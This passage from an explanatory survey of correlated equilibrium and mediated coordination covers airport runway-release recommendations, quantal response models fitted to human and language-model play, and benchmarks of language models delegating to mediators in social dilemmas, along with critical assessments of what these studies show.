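A coordinator may have only a rough estimate of these costs. Im and colleagues add a random error to the coordinator's estimate of what an agent would gain by disobeying. Each agent has one error, which shifts all of its comparisons equally. The method requires that each agent be willing to obey each recommendation with at least a chosen probability. If the errors are normally distributed and the required probability is 90%, obeying has to beat every alternative by at least about 1.28 standard deviations. The smaller margin at the crossing is 2, so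 the light still meets this requirement if the standard deviation is at most about 1.56. The constraints remain linear, but raising the required probability tightens them, and eventually no distribution may satisfy them all.

With many agents the linear program becomes too large to solve, so Im and colleagues instead list single profiles from which no agent would want to deviate on its own, each with the required safety margin. Any mixture of these profiles satisfies all the constraints, so the coordinator only has to choose the mixture with the lowest total cost.

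The method was tested in simulations of an airport where five airlines decide which of their aircraft to release towards two runways. Each airline minimises its own delays, giving more weight to larger aircraft, and the coordinator minimises the total. In heavy traffic, recommendations from both the full program and the shorter method reduced weighted delays compared with first come, first served, the current practice. The full program did best, but with nine aircraft it took longer than the four minutes available for each decision. The shorter method met the deadline with fourteen aircraft, equivalent to about 210 departures an hour. When the estimates contained errors and the method ignored them, at least one airline gained by disobeying its recommendations in 10–20% of trials. The rate was lower when the method took the errors into account.

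These results provide little evidence about the value of correlation. The total cost of a mixture is an average over its profiles, so no mixture can have a lower total cost than the best single profile on the list. The method therefore selects a pure Nash equilibrium, which the coordinator could just as well announce in public.

The tests are also weak evidence about scale. Nine aircraft allow only 2⁹ = 512 release plans, and Conitzer and Korzhyk were solving linear programs with 2,500 variables in 2011, so the software may have caused much of the delay. The shorter method built its list by checking every plan, 16,384 of them for fourteen aircraft, so the simulations do not show that it avoids exponential growth. Some games also have no pure equilibrium with the required margin, which leaves the list empty. No real airline took part in the tests.

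Security patrols, such as the randomised airport checkpoints, apply the leadership models in practice, but they do not test correlated equilibrium, because nobody sends the attacker a recommendation. They can provide evidence on whether commitment deters attackers. Evidence on correlation would have to come from a case where the leader sends different private messages to several followers, or to followers who have private information.

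### Predicting the choices of people and language models

Software agents that share a goal still have to settle on one way of working together. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that teams of language models are unstable because nothing selects among several reasonable conventions. One model may divide up the work while another expects to debate and merge the answers. A mediator could choose the convention, but they instead reward each agent for keeping its choices somewhat random, which under certain conditions leaves only one equilibrium. When they used this method to control models' prompts without retraining the models, scores on reasoning and planning tasks were on average 4.3 percentage points higher than with comparable methods.

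Researchers also want to predict what agents will do when their interests differ. In a quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of imperfect players, the players randomise independently, and each chooses better actions more often than worse ones. In logit, the most common version, one parameter sets how strongly choices respond to payoffs.

Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, apply the same idea to joint distributions. They allow each obedience constraint to fail by a limited amount, called slack. In the first version of Chicken, for example, both drivers always swerving violates the constraints by 1, so it is allowed only if the slack is at least 1. The model predicts the allowed distribution with the highest entropy (the one that spreads probability most evenly), which is always unique. With no slack the prediction is a correlated equilibrium,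 and with enough slack it makes every action profile equally likely.

Zhao and colleagues fitted the model to published data on people playing twelve games with two players and two actions each. They measured the gap between predicted and observed frequencies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match:

| Model | Average divergence over the twelve games |
|---|---|
| **Mixed Nash equilibrium** | 0.0847 |
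| **Correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy** | 0.0847 |
| **Logit quantal response, one parameter** | 0.0093 |
| **Correlated quantal response, one slack** | 0.0072 |
| **Correlated quantal response, a slack for each action** | 0.0040 |

The first two rows are identical because the two concepts make the same prediction in all twelve games. Correlation alone therefore adds nothing here, and the improvement comes from allowing mistakes. The comparison in the last row also favors its model, which has four slacks when two players have two actions each. Only three of the four profile frequencies are independent, because they sum to one. When each model has one parameter, the correlated model fits better in six games, logit fits better in five, and they tie in one.

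For the same games, Zhao and colleagues collected 201,600 decisions from six OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5. When language models played each other, the average divergence was 0.235 for the correlated model and 0.243 for logit. Both figures are far higher than for people, so neither theory describes the language models well. For games between a person and a language model, which were never actually played, Zhao and colleagues combined the choice frequencies of people and language models as if the two had chosen independently. Logit fitted these combined frequencies better, with a divergence of 0.089 against 0.100 for the correlated model.

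In seven larger two-player games, with three to seven actions, the correlated model fitted better than the logit model for 111 of 147 pairings of language models. The logit model fitted better for 24, and neither was clearly better for the other 12. In a three-player game, the correlated model fitted better for all 56 combinations of language models.

These figures measure how closely each model fits existing data, and Zhao and colleagues did not test predictions of new play. The figures also do not show that language models correlate their actions. Each request described one simultaneous game, with no history, no shared signal and no information about the opponent's identity. Two language models answering separately have essentially nothing to correlate on, so a better fit to their choices most likely reflects the additional parameters. The researchers also did not test whether a language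 model would obey a private recommendation, because they never gave one.

### Handing the move to a mediator

A mediator who only recommends cannot bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when both players choose at once, but one who acts for the players can. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. Each player may delegate their move to a mediator with a published rule. If both delegate, the mediator cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that one. A player's payoffs are then as follows:

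| | The other delegates | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| **Cooperate** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than either alternative, and is better if the other player delegates too.

Players also hand over their moves when they accept the draw of a coarse correlated equilibrium in advance. But there the others' moves stay the same if one player refuses, so a player who refused to cooperate would get 3. Here the mediator sees who has delegated and adjusts the moves it makes for them, as in Castiglioni and colleagues' agreements, which leaders can leave. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) restates the general result: if every player strictly prefers some action profile to a Nash equilibrium, delegation can make the payoffs of that profile an equilibrium outcome. It is still an equilibrium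 for everyone to defect without delegating.

Tewolde and colleagues tested delegation and other devices on language models. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with step-by-step reasoning and one without. They played the prisoner's dilemma, a small traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a three-player public goods game, with instructions to maximise their own points. Each model proposed a mediator, the models voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winner. Every combination of models played three times, for more than 50,000 decisions.

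The benchmark compares this with playing the game repeatedly, with showing players how new partners behaved in the past, and with contracts that make payments depend on actions. On its scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The "after selection" column comes from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

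| Device | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation, full history** | 0.23 | – |
| **Reputation, short history** | 0.32 | – |
| **Repeated play** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| **Delegation to a mediator** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any device, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time, and selection among models lowered payoffs further. With delegation, selection removed the models that used the mediator badly, so the perfect score applies only to the models that remained.

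With delegation, both versions of Gemini and Claude scored between 0.85 and 0.87, GPT-5.2 scored 0.76, Qwen3-30B 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.24. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. In some cases GPT-4o identified delegating as the dominant choice in its reasoning but still randomised to be unpredictable.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the mediators the models proposed made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, where some models' proposals were likely to fail.

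These scores measure how well the models work out their own interest when the prompt gives the payoffs. They also depend on a mediator that always carries out its published rule and on players who cannot take back a delegated move.
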